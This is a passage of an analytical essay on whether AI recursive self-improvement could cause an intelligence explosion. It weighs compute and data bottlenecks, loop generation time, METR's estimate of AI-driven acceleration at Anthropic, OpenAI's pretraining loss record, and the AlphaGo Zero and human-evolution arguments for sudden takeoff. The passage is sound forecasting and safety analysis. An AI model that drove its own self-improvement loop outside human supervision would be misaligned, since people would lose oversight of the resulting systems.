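Data could impose a similar limit. The paper cites an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering the text used in early training may bring only a one-time gain, but AI might keep producing new tasks for the later rounds. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts that a shortage of data would slow the process. But it argues that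 automated researchers could first invent an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, and would then not need millions of recordings of people doing each job. This is plausible, but it assumes that AI can find such an algorithm before the shortage slows it down, and human researchers have not found one.

### More researchers, the same chips

AI researchers usually have to test their ideas, which takes compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. If an automated laboratory had a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, they might spend much of their time waiting for compute.

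Economists describe such situations with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The usual choice here gives labour and compute equal weight:

output = (½ · labour^ρ + ½ · compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The substitution parameter ρ (rho) sets how well labour and compute can stand in for each other. Suppose labour, compute and output all start at 1, and labour then grows without limit while compute stays at 1. If ρ is negative, labour^ρ shrinks towards zero, and output approaches (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −1 this limit is 2, so no number of researchers can do more than double output. For ρ = −0.2 the limit is 32.

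| ρ | Output with 2 times the labour | With 100 times | With 10,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0 (limiting case) | 1.41 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 1.43 | 17 | 652 | No limit |

The hundredfold column roughly matches a guess in the essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023) about the effective increase in researchers once AI can do every research task. The essay also cites an estimate that staff account for only 18% of the cost of training a leading model, so replacing them with cheap AI would free little money for chips. Most of the benefit would have to come from the extra researchers, and that benefit depends on ρ.

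Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well compute and researchers substitute for each other. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine how the companies' mix of the two changed as the price of compute changed relative to wages. If compute gets 10% cheaper relative to staff and companies respond by using much more than 10% more of it per researcher, the two are good substitutes. If compute per researcher hardly changes, companies evidently need both.

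Two models gave opposite answers about whether labour can substitute for compute in AI research. In the basic model, it could do so easily. In the second, which accounted for frontier experiments growing along with the largest AI systems, researchers could hardly do without more compute. The result therefore depends on whether an idea that works on a small network also works on a large one, and the data can't settle that.

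More data of the same kind may not help much. In the table, doubling labour raises output to 1.33 if ρ = −1 and to 1.40 if ρ = −0.2, a difference that would be hard to detect in a real company. With unlimited labour, output rises to 2 in the first case and 32 in the second. Measuring ρ from ordinary changes in staffing therefore requires extrapolating a tiny difference over an enormous range, and ρ itself might change over that range.

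*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, possibly using AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Given the numbers above, an experiment that multiplied AI labour by a hundred would be far more informative than a survey about doubling it.

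Eth and Davidson accept that limited compute would slow progress but think researchers could work around it. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments as well as for finished models, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year. This helps if experiments can stay the same size. If researchers have to test ideas on systems near the frontier, which keeps moving, larger experiments may use up the savings. More capable AI researchers might also choose better experiments and learn more from each one. The production function above leaves this out because it includes the number of researchers but not their ability.

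Compute is unlikely to stay fixed. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable AI brings in revenue that can pay for more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a software feedback loop from two slower ones, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. A shortage of compute might therefore only slow a takeoff, spreading it over the years it takes to build factories.

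### How long one turn of the loop takes

In the equations so far, every gain feeds back immediately. But someone has to write the code, run the experiments, train the new system and put it to work before it can contribute. Ord argues that the generation time, or how long one full turn of the loop takes, determines whether growth can have a vertical asymptote.

He reasons that if every turn takes at least some minimum time, such as a day, only finitely many turns fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total on that date is finite, however fast the gains increase. Reaching infinity by a fixed date requires infinitely many turns before it, so the turns must shrink towards zero, and they must shrink quickly enough. Turns of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, all fit into two years, but with turns of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit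 and the process never gets through infinitely many turns.

The size of the gains hardly affects whether capability has an asymptote. If every turn takes the same time, there is no asymptote even when capability is squared each turn, whereas adding the same small amount each turn is enough to produce one if the turns shorten fast enough. Ord cites a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers double computing speed and then, running twice as fast, need half the time for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the model fits infinitely many doublings into four years.

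A minimum generation time also changes the forecast from Eth and Davidson's equations. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, suppose for illustration that each generation doubles software efficiency and takes at least three months. The first twelve doublings take about 82 months, after which the limit binds and efficiency grows sixteenfold a year. At month 110, when efficiency would become infinite without the minimum, software is about two million times as efficient as at the start. That growth would still be enough for almost any scenario that people worry about.

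Training is the most obvious source of such a minimum, because a new model can't help with research until its training run has finished. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could use better algorithms to shorten training. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time. It can also split the gain, but it can't get the full speedup and the full improvement together. If it always chooses the better model, each training run will still take months.

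Other loops are much faster, such as an agent rewriting the software around itself. Ord doubts that these loops could achieve much on their own, because they improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out of improvements to make there. At the other extreme, developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. Ord suggests that companies report their generation times, particularly for initial training on text and later training on tasks with checkable answers.

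He thinks an explosion might go through four phases. Progress is exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers. It then accelerates as AI shortens each turn of the feedback loop, continues at a much faster exponential rate once the turns can't get any shorter, and finally levels off as improvements run out.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion from different equations. He defines a reproduction number, which works much like Yudkowsky's multiplier k: gains grow from one turn of the loop to the next if it is above 1. It equals

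(share of the gain that survives development × strength of the feedback) / rate at which progress gets harder.

Adding staff or chips speeds up research without changing this number in his basic model. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself, and a self-sustaining loop may at first look like ordinary progress. Once research is very fast, the length of the cycle limits how quickly gains grow, by the same formula as for k. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a gain takes at least ten months to double. Hiring more researchers can't reduce that minimum, but cutting the cycle to three months halves it.

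The reproduction number also falls as the easy improvements run out. In Burtsev's main example, capability runs from 0 today to 1, the limit of the current approach, and the rate at which progress gets harder is 2/(1 − capability). If the surviving feedback has a strength of 5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the reproduction number is 2.5 at the start, 1.25 at a capability of 0.5 and 0.5 at a capability of 0.8. The loop stops sustaining itself at a capability of 0.6, where the reproduction number reaches 1. A new approach to AI could raise the limit and restart the loop.

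Burtsev also extends the model to several organisations that learn from one another. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.6 from its own work, and half of any gain at one reappears at the other. Neither loop could sustain itself alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. This would be recursive self-improvement without the locality that foom requires, since neither laboratory needs to pull ahead of the other.

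### How strong the loop is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines the returns to research (r) with how much software improvements raise AI capability and how much capability improvements raise research effort. A 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's ECI score. With r = 1, the loop sustains itself if that 0.065-point gain raises research effort by at least 1%, so each full ECI point would have to raise research effort by at least about 15%.

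The paper estimates the actual figure at 9% per ECI point. It spreads the fourfold productivity increase that Anthropic's staff reported from using Claude over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Taken at face value, this estimate gives the loop a little over half the strength it needs. But the fourfold figure is probably too high, and making staff more productive does not speed up research in proportion if experiments are also a constraint.

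Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, makes a more sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), based partly on the same model. He puts the shortfall much higher and argues that the loop would have to become roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Much of the gap between these estimates could come from how far one believes people's accounts of their own productivity. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, technical workers put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains come to between 2% and 4% per point, which would leave the loop about three and a half to seven times too weak.

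Naam also argues that AI may have to keep improving just to maintain the current pace of progress. Companies have needed exponentially more resources for each further advance, and ideas are getting harder to find, so AI's help might only offset the growing difficulty. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives a precedent from chipmaking, where new technologies such as extreme ultraviolet lithography kept Moore's law going without speeding it up. If AI research is similar, AI could do most of the research while progress continued at its old rate.

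The main weakness in these calculations is that they use an average. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that the benefit per ECI point will rise, noting that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If, in an extreme case, the whole fourfold gain had come from the last four of the 16 points, each of those four would have raised productivity by about 41%, far above the threshold, though the average over all 16 would still be 9%. Ord adds that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because what happens later depends on returns that nobody has yet observed. Naam himself calls for better data and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. He expects AI to advance incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

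### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert, who has worked on training language models, bases his argument more on what the work is like than on estimates. He expects AI to become central to its own development, but with so much friction that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect. He calls this "lossy self-improvement". A takeoff would require AI to keep producing better successors, each successor to bring larger gains than the last, and the process to lose no efficiency. Lambert argues that friction undermines all three conditions.

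One limit on the feedback loop is that AI can automate only a narrow range of research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss on a test set, but a lower loss does not always make a model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. According to Lambert, more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without damaging other abilities. He recalls that AutoML, software that searched for better network designs automatically, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

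Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples and has so far taken the low-hanging fruit. Its first contributions may be impressive but a poor guide to how much it can reach later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a related point about parts of a system that AI can't improve. If two necessary processes each use half the compute and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, the total falls by only about half. This produces a growth spurt that ends unless AI starts to improve the other process too.

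Lambert's second source of friction is coordination. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and perhaps something from thirty or forty, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Like Salvaggio, he adds that similar agents tend to propose similar solutions. He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If a share f of the work can be divided among n workers and the rest has to be done in sequence, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

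1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

With f = 0.9, ten workers make the job 5.3 times faster, a hundred make it 9.2 times faster, and no number of workers can make it more than 10 times faster.

The third limit he describes is politics. Even if AI proposes the experiments, people will decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute, and he does not expect a company to let AI run that much equipment unsupervised.

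These frictions are real, but most of them would be smaller if people did not still do part of the work. If AI learns to choose the tasks and judge the results, a smaller share of the work will have to wait for a person. Raising f from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law from 10 times to 100 times. Lambert expects AI to run into the same coordination problem, and some steps, such as waiting for a training run, would remain sequential whoever managed them. But he gives no strong reason why AI would stop improving at the kind of judgement he describes. His claim that models lack it was an observation about early 2026, and his forecast covers only the next few years.

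In a 2026 research note for METR, two of the researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* review the possible bottlenecks, including data, experiments, compute and abilities too narrow to help with the rest of AI research. They do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

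Progress can also be fast when the feedback loop weakens with each cycle. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times faster but then has no further effect on its pace. The curve of progress keeps its old shape, and there is no explosion in either of the senses that researchers use, but each year brings advances that would otherwise have taken a decade.

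## How much AI now speeds up AI research

In 2022 Christiano predicted that AI would speed up AI research at first slightly and later radically, with no special threshold at which self-improvement takes over. If he was right, AI should make this research perhaps 10% faster, then 50%, then 100%, while the same systems become useful in other fields.

If there were a sharp threshold, the pace of research would instead stay close to its old trend, perhaps for years, until some system could do the crucial parts itself, and would then rise many times over within weeks or months. Nobody seems to have made exactly this forecast in advance. Yudkowsky came close in 2008 when he described a "baby" AI and a later foom, but he did not estimate how much AI would help its programmers before then. Soares predicted sudden jumps, but they did not depend on self-improvement. A modest speed-up today would therefore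 support Christiano's prediction without refuting Yudkowsky's or Soares's.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

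Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR included models that Anthropic had never released, which matters because a model may help with research inside the company long before it is released, or without ever being released.

METR estimates that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the old rate, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

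The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons for the gap. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case some of the later rise doesn't reflect real improvement. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a less accurate measure of ability.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

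A company can also speed up by buying more chips, hiring more people or having a few good ideas. METR was confident that it could rule out more chips as the explanation. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so compute could explain an acceleration only if it had started to grow faster. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found that faster growth in compute does not account for the change.

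METR relied more on judgement for the rest of the attribution. Using staffing figures, employee surveys, records of AI use and the company's own analyses of how much AI was helping, it guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and called this substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025.

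The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all the research. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.2, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6. For all developers, the estimate of 1.4 gives a factor of about 1.3, assuming the same 80% applies. Both factors leave out any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

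Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work.

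The redacted evidence may not be stronger than the published evidence. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless assumes that the redacted evidence is stronger. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he treats the benchmark index as merely the part of the case that METR was free to make.

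Anthropic's estimates were slightly lower than METR's. The company wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still considered a speed-up above two plausible. Some informed outsiders had expected much less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

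### One jump or a faster climb?

A single leap can raise the average speed of progress. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one big step with Mythos, Anthropic's largest type of model, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in the first Mythos model to human research, so that step would be little evidence of AI improving AI.

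The unreleased models weaken this reading, because scores kept rising quickly after the step. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. That fit still includes an acceleration, but one smaller than 1.9. The user also suspected that two of the unreleased models were versions of models already on the graph, which would mean there are fewer independent data points than there appear to be.

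The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more serious challenge in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). On the public version of the index, frontier progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate until late 2025, when it also became about twice as fast. Nobody attributed the 2024 acceleration to AI assistance, when coding agents were still poor. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore be the same one-off gain from reasoning training, a year later.

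This would explain both the size of the change and the lower figure for all developers. It is partly compatible with METR's conclusion, since METR also thought that causes other than AI had contributed in late 2025. METR still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, and its judgement deserves some weight because it had access to internal measures of reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist lacked. But those measures are redacted, so outsiders cannot see how well METR's judgement answers the objection. If the gain was a one-off, Anthropic should continue progressing at a steady, higher rate, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should keep raising the rate.

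### The work that Claude leads

Companies also measure how much of the work AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, proposed that developers regularly publish the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. The first measurement distinguishes work on which AI collaborates from work that it leads by making the more consequential decisions (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude led, with people providing only high-level supervision, rose from 1% to 26% in five months. Campbell (2026) reported the 26% figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

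This is a large change in who does the work, but it doesn't translate directly into speed. Suppose the 26% used to take up 26% of the staff's time and now takes none, and nothing else has changed. The staff would then finish the same work in 74% of the time, which is about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true effect could be greater, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be smaller if people spend a lot of time checking the results, or if some of the 26% is work that would not otherwise have been done. In a study of Anthropic's staff, the company's *Societal Impacts* found that 27% of the work done with Claude's help was of this kind, such as building convenient but inessential tools.

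### Why more code is not as much more research

The most widely quoted figure is the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports 80%, and a headline from The Decoder reports over 90%. Either figure is compatible with a large or small gain in research.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has analysed the difference, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Suppose AI makes coding ten times as fast for a researcher who spends half her time coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. How much her research speeds up overall depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of the other work.

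If a researcher splits her time equally between coding and other work, and AI makes her coding ten times faster, her total output rises by much less than ten times. When every finding needs a fixed amount of coding and other work, the time per finding falls from 1 to 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, so she produces about 1.8 times as many findings and 1.8 times as much code. Even if coding took no time, both could at most double.

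If extra code can partly substitute for thought, for instance by letting her try many ideas instead of working out which is best, a simple formula is

research = √(code × other work).

She still does best to split her time equally, so she writes ten times as much code, but her research output rises only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

| Assumption | Growth in code | Growth in research |
|---|---|---|
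| Code cannot replace other work | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Code can partly replace other work | 10 times | 3.2 times |

A very large rise in code is therefore evidence that people are using more code for each finding. It rules out the first row but does not show that research has grown as much as code. One reader of Kwa's post describes a team that can test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Both rows also leave out the compute that experiments need, which does not become more plentiful when code becomes easier to produce.

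The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about twelve hours. But these tasks have clear goals that someone has already chosen, so they test whether AI can carry out a piece of research work, not whether that work was worth doing or was delaying the rest of the research.

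It is also hard to measure the speedup by asking researchers how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research, partly because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. The survey summary also counted one missing answer as a "no".

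A controlled trial is better in principle. Using data from February to June 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers take 20% longer over their tasks. A second trial, with newer tools from August 2025, worked less well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do any tasks without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the people who gain most from AI, which would make the measured benefit too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. The earlier slowdown is no guide to the effect of AI in late 2026, but no equally rigorous measurement has replaced it.

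### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a record of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss discussed earlier:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the text that actually came next).

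According to a summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct continuation, and 0.76 to 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed, for METR, the losses of thirteen models that OpenAI had tested on the same text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. They fitted two straight lines to the losses, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Under a scaling law of the kind DragonGod cited, steady growth in compute should make each year's fall slightly smaller than the last, so something else must have changed.

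AI assistance is one possible explanation, but there is a more ordinary one. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated human ideas and used compute it could not exploit before, the loss would drop suddenly without any help from AI. This is an overhang in the sense used earlier. The user calls this the hypothesis to beat, without claiming to have proved it, and the timing fits well.

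Even the sevenfold figure is a poor measure of how much faster AI capabilities are improving. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write working code and solve scientific problems. The broader capability indexes also show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers have suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it has reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

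Pachocki seems to think the largest effect of AI on pretraining is still to come. He wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the one it had brought in mathematics.

### A gradual start

Christiano's prediction has held up well so far. AI appears to have sped up progress at Anthropic by considerably less than a factor of two since October 2025, while people still led about three-quarters of the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers reported "signs of life". In the same period, OpenAI's model with a loss of about 0.76 was producing groundbreaking mathematics, so AI did not become good at its own development before everything else.

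Better AI is probably helping people build better AI sooner. METR's attribution is stronger evidence for this than any single trend, because the breaks in the trends have other plausible causes. This does not show that the feedback loop sustains itself, which would require each improvement to speed up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next one.

Even if the speedup starts gradually, it could increase suddenly later. By the logic of Amdahl's law, automating half of the research can at most double its speed, but going from 90% to 99% automation raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times.

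Even if AI took over research at a steady rate, with no special threshold in its abilities, most of the acceleration would come near the end. Judged only by the pace of progress, this might look very much like AI crossing a threshold. Shortages of compute and the length of training runs would keep the real speed-up below its theoretical maximum, but nobody has measured by how much. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details behind that finding.

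Later measurements may be less informative because Anthropic's models score near the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks, which can make progress look slower than it is. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the same problem with public models in the abilities that matter most for AI research.

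## Sudden jumps in capability without self-improvement

### If seed AI goes, should foom go too?

On LessWrong, the main reason to expect foom had been recursive self-improvement, which people pictured as a seed AI rewriting itself. DragonGod's 2023 post also argued that if the first AI as capable as people comes from deep learning and can't rewrite itself in this way, anyone who expected foom because of seed AI should now be less confident of it. Many people instead seemed to DragonGod to have given up on seed AI while remaining just as confident of foom.

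DragonGod used a story from Yudkowsky to explain why this looked suspicious. A man decides to buy a diamond-studded, million-dollar laptop because it is shiny. Later he decides that he should spend his money on getting laptops to people who have none, and concludes that the best way is to buy the same laptop, since that stimulates the economy. When someone's reasons change completely but the conclusion stays the same, the new reasons are probably excuses.

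But recursive self-improvement was never the only argument for foom, even before deep learning. In 2008, Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* described the arrival of human intelligence as a break with the past that involved no recursive self-improvement. The LessWrong wiki's *Recursive Self-Improvement* mentions two more reasons: unused hardware and the chance of running into a series of very easy problems.

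They don't fully answer the charge, though. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 2008 someone gave seed AI a 50% chance of causing foom and all other causes combined an independent 40% chance. Their overall estimate would have been 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70%. Ruling out seed AI lowers it to 40%. If they had given the other causes 80%, the estimate would fall only from 90% to 80%. In both cases it should fall, unless new evidence has made the other causes more likely.

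### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky thought such evidence arrived in October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of this Go program had learned from human experts' games and used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both and learned only by playing against itself. At each turn it looked ahead, using the network's guesses to decide which lines of play to explore. This search found better moves than the guesses alone, and the training program adjusted the network to make its guesses closer to those moves. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero was better than any human player.

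In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) used AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson, who had argued that accumulated knowledge and many specialised components would keep any one project from pulling far ahead. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. Its design was simpler than its predecessor's, and it came from one company. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than all of them. Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

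AlphaGo Zero learned fast, and its training contained a feedback loop, because a better network played better games, which made better training material. But DeepMind's researchers had designed and fixed the learning method in advance, and getting better at Go did not make the program any better at designing learning methods.

Greenblatt estimates from DeepMind's published graph that one version of the program rose from about 2,400 Elo points, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human, to 4,000 between hours 15 and 40 of training. Its total training computation rose less than threefold in that time. Under the Elo formula, a 1,600-point gap means the stronger player is favored by 10,000 to 1. He warns that such curves exaggerate the speed, and estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation if researchers choose the best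 network for each computing budget. Go programs as a group also took many years to pass through the human range.

DragonGod objected that Go is unusually easy to practise. The rules determine exactly who has won, and a computer can play millions of games against itself at no risk. No comparable rule determines whether someone has run a company well. Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that people also had a closed game with clear rules, yet needed centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. That is a good reply to the view that human expertise is hard to surpass, but it doesn't provide a clear way to judge success in other kinds of work.

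Since then, training in some other fields has become more like training in Go. Developers now train language models on programming and mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) credits this method with much of the models' recent progress in reasoning and coding. The models still struggle in open-ended situations where it is unclear what to reward. The objection therefore applies to a smaller range of work than it did in 2023.

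Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like sorting algorithms or linear regression, which also outperform people at many narrow tasks. He expected AI as broad as the human economy to need complicated combinations of such tools, so he learned little from the discovery of another one. When a reader suggested that he should change his mind if AI systems kept becoming more capable without becoming more complex, Hanson agreed that this was a reasonable test.

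Language models, a single kind of network trained mainly to predict text, now write programs, prove theorems and answer medical questions. This is some evidence against the view that each field needs its own components. But developers needed years of work and enormous amounts of compute to build these models, and several companies reached similar abilities at about the same time. Yudkowsky seems to have been more right about how general a simple method can be, and Hanson about how hard it is for one project to get far ahead of the others.

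AlphaGo made a sudden jump in capability look more plausible to Soares and Yudkowsky, but it was also evidence against seed AI, which would improve itself by editing its own readable code, as the likely route. Soares and Bensinger report that in January 2015 Soares gave deep learning a 10% to 40% chance of leading all the way to AI as general as people, and that he and Yudkowsky raised their estimates considerably after AlphaGo.

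### From chimpanzees to people

Board games are narrow, so the argument for a jump in general ability relies more on human evolution. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the speed of takeoff, Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. Natural selection did not add very many genes after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split. Yet people can do metallurgy and nuclear physics with brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people. Yudkowsky infers that a small change in the design of a mind can bring many skills at once.

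Soares expects AI to become suddenly more powerful when it crosses either the threshold that separates humans from chimpanzees or the one at which it can improve itself, whichever comes first. Self-improvement might come first in a small, clean program, but he expects it to come later in a huge, opaque network, perhaps too late to matter. He believes in the threshold between chimpanzees and humans because all the sciences seem to use the same mental machinery. He would be extremely surprised if a general method produced AI that was as good as people at astrophysics but not at biochemistry.

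Christiano thinks the comparison is misleading because evolution did not select for scientific ability. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo calls this the "changing selection pressures" argument. Chimpanzees are of little use for research because they were not selected for it, and people outdo them by much less at the tasks they were selected for. AI companies select for useful work at every stage. The AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would therefore already do a good deal of valuable work, and the step from there to human ability would be one of many.

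Yudkowsky replied that different circumstances show only that AI could take a smoother path, not that it will. He argued that whatever evolution was selecting for, it reached a point where a small change in design had a huge effect, so such points exist. He did concede to Christiano that deep learning may make AI broadly useful before it becomes deep, because adjusting weights lets a network absorb shallow patterns over a much wider range than an animal can. He described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as broader than a chimpanzee in some ways but less deep.

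The disagreement depends on whether AI developers would overlook such a change. Thousands of researchers are looking for cheap ways to improve AI. They would normally find a small, valuable change early, while their systems are weak and the change makes only a modest difference. It could cause a large jump later only if everyone had overlooked it, or if it had no effect until some other part was in place. A jump may have been more likely in Go because few companies were competing to build Go programs.

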